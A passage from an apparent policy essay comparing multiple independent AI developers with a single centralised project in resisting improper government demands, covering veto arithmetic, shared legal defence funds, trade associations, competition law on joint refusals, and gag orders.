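Several independent projects have clear advantages over a single one. If a government asks one developer for something improper, employees at the others can object in public, and users can compare what the different models say. An official who wants to hide a flaw has to persuade every developer. With a single project, nobody outside it would have a comparable model, and the people best able to spot an abuse would work for the organization committing it.

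Having several projects gives little protection against capability demands, though. If a government needs only one of three companies to comply, and each independently refuses half the time, the government gets its way 87.5 percent of the time. If a single project instead gave three allied governments a veto each, and each independently consented to an unusual request half the time, the request would succeed only 12.5 percent of the time. The single project would be safer in this respect because all three governments would have to consent.

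Such vetoes would have to survive pressure, and an American-led project might never grant them. Hastings-Woodhouse instead suggests a board of technical experts, empowered by Congress to block major decisions, and a protected way for staff to dissent. These could help, but if a president could dismiss or ignore the board, there would be no outside company that could refuse to cooperate. A private developer at least has its own lawyers, money and shareholders. Centralising is therefore a large risk, and having several companies would be safer unless the project's rules were very hard to change.

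### How small firms could defend themselves

In the worked example, small separated firms that refuse 30 percent of the time would need to refuse only 35 percent of the time to match the integrated giants in resisting capability demands. Shared legal help might achieve that. If a case cost $10 million, thirty developers could each pay about $330,000, much less than any of them would spend fighting alone.

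Small litigants have won with help from nonprofits. Nicholas Merrill won against the FBI with the American Civil Liberties Union, and FIRE represented Kassandra Rosado and Mark Hodges, who won an injunction against federal officials over the removal of her Facebook group and his app. These cases suggest that a firm can beat the government without its own legal department, as long as the courts are independent. But nonprofits prefer cases that raise large principles, so a developer in a routine dispute over a contract clause might find no one to take the case.

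The evidence for trade associations is weaker. Several filed briefs in support of Anthropic, which won in California and lost in Washington, so the effect of the briefs is unclear. Associations can speak for members who are afraid to speak for themselves, which matters when a government punishes critics. Sitaraman expects conflicting interests to stop a fragmented industry from capturing the government. Those conflicts would also make it harder for associations to keep their members united against the government, and each company would be tempted to leave the burden to the others.

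Refusing together is harder still, because one firm can profit by taking work that the others refuse, as xAI was ready to do when workers at Google and OpenAI asked their employers to join Anthropic in refusing. A joint refusal may also be illegal. In 1983 the private lawyers who defended most of Washington's poorest defendants refused new cases until the city paid them more. The city gave in within about two weeks, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott had broken competition law. Developers who refused a military use on principle could argue that they weren't seeking more money, though a court might not accept the distinction. Competition law gives companies much more freedom to sue or petition Congress together.

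Germany's experience suggests some caution about building strong industry bodies. Firms joined cartels to protect their own interests, and the Nazi state then used those cartels to direct them. An AI association that could bind its members, set their standards and see their plans would give a government a single organisation to pressure. A legal defence fund would be safer, because it could pay for a member's lawsuit without the power to make members comply.

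Secrecy limits even a well-designed fund. A company under a gag order may be able to hire a lawyer but not ask its competitors for help, and companies that have received the same demand may not find out about each other. A law that let recipients tell a shared, security-cleared lawyer about the demand would help small firms more than a larger fund would. Giants such as Microsoft need such a lawyer less, because they receive enough gag orders to see the pattern themselves.
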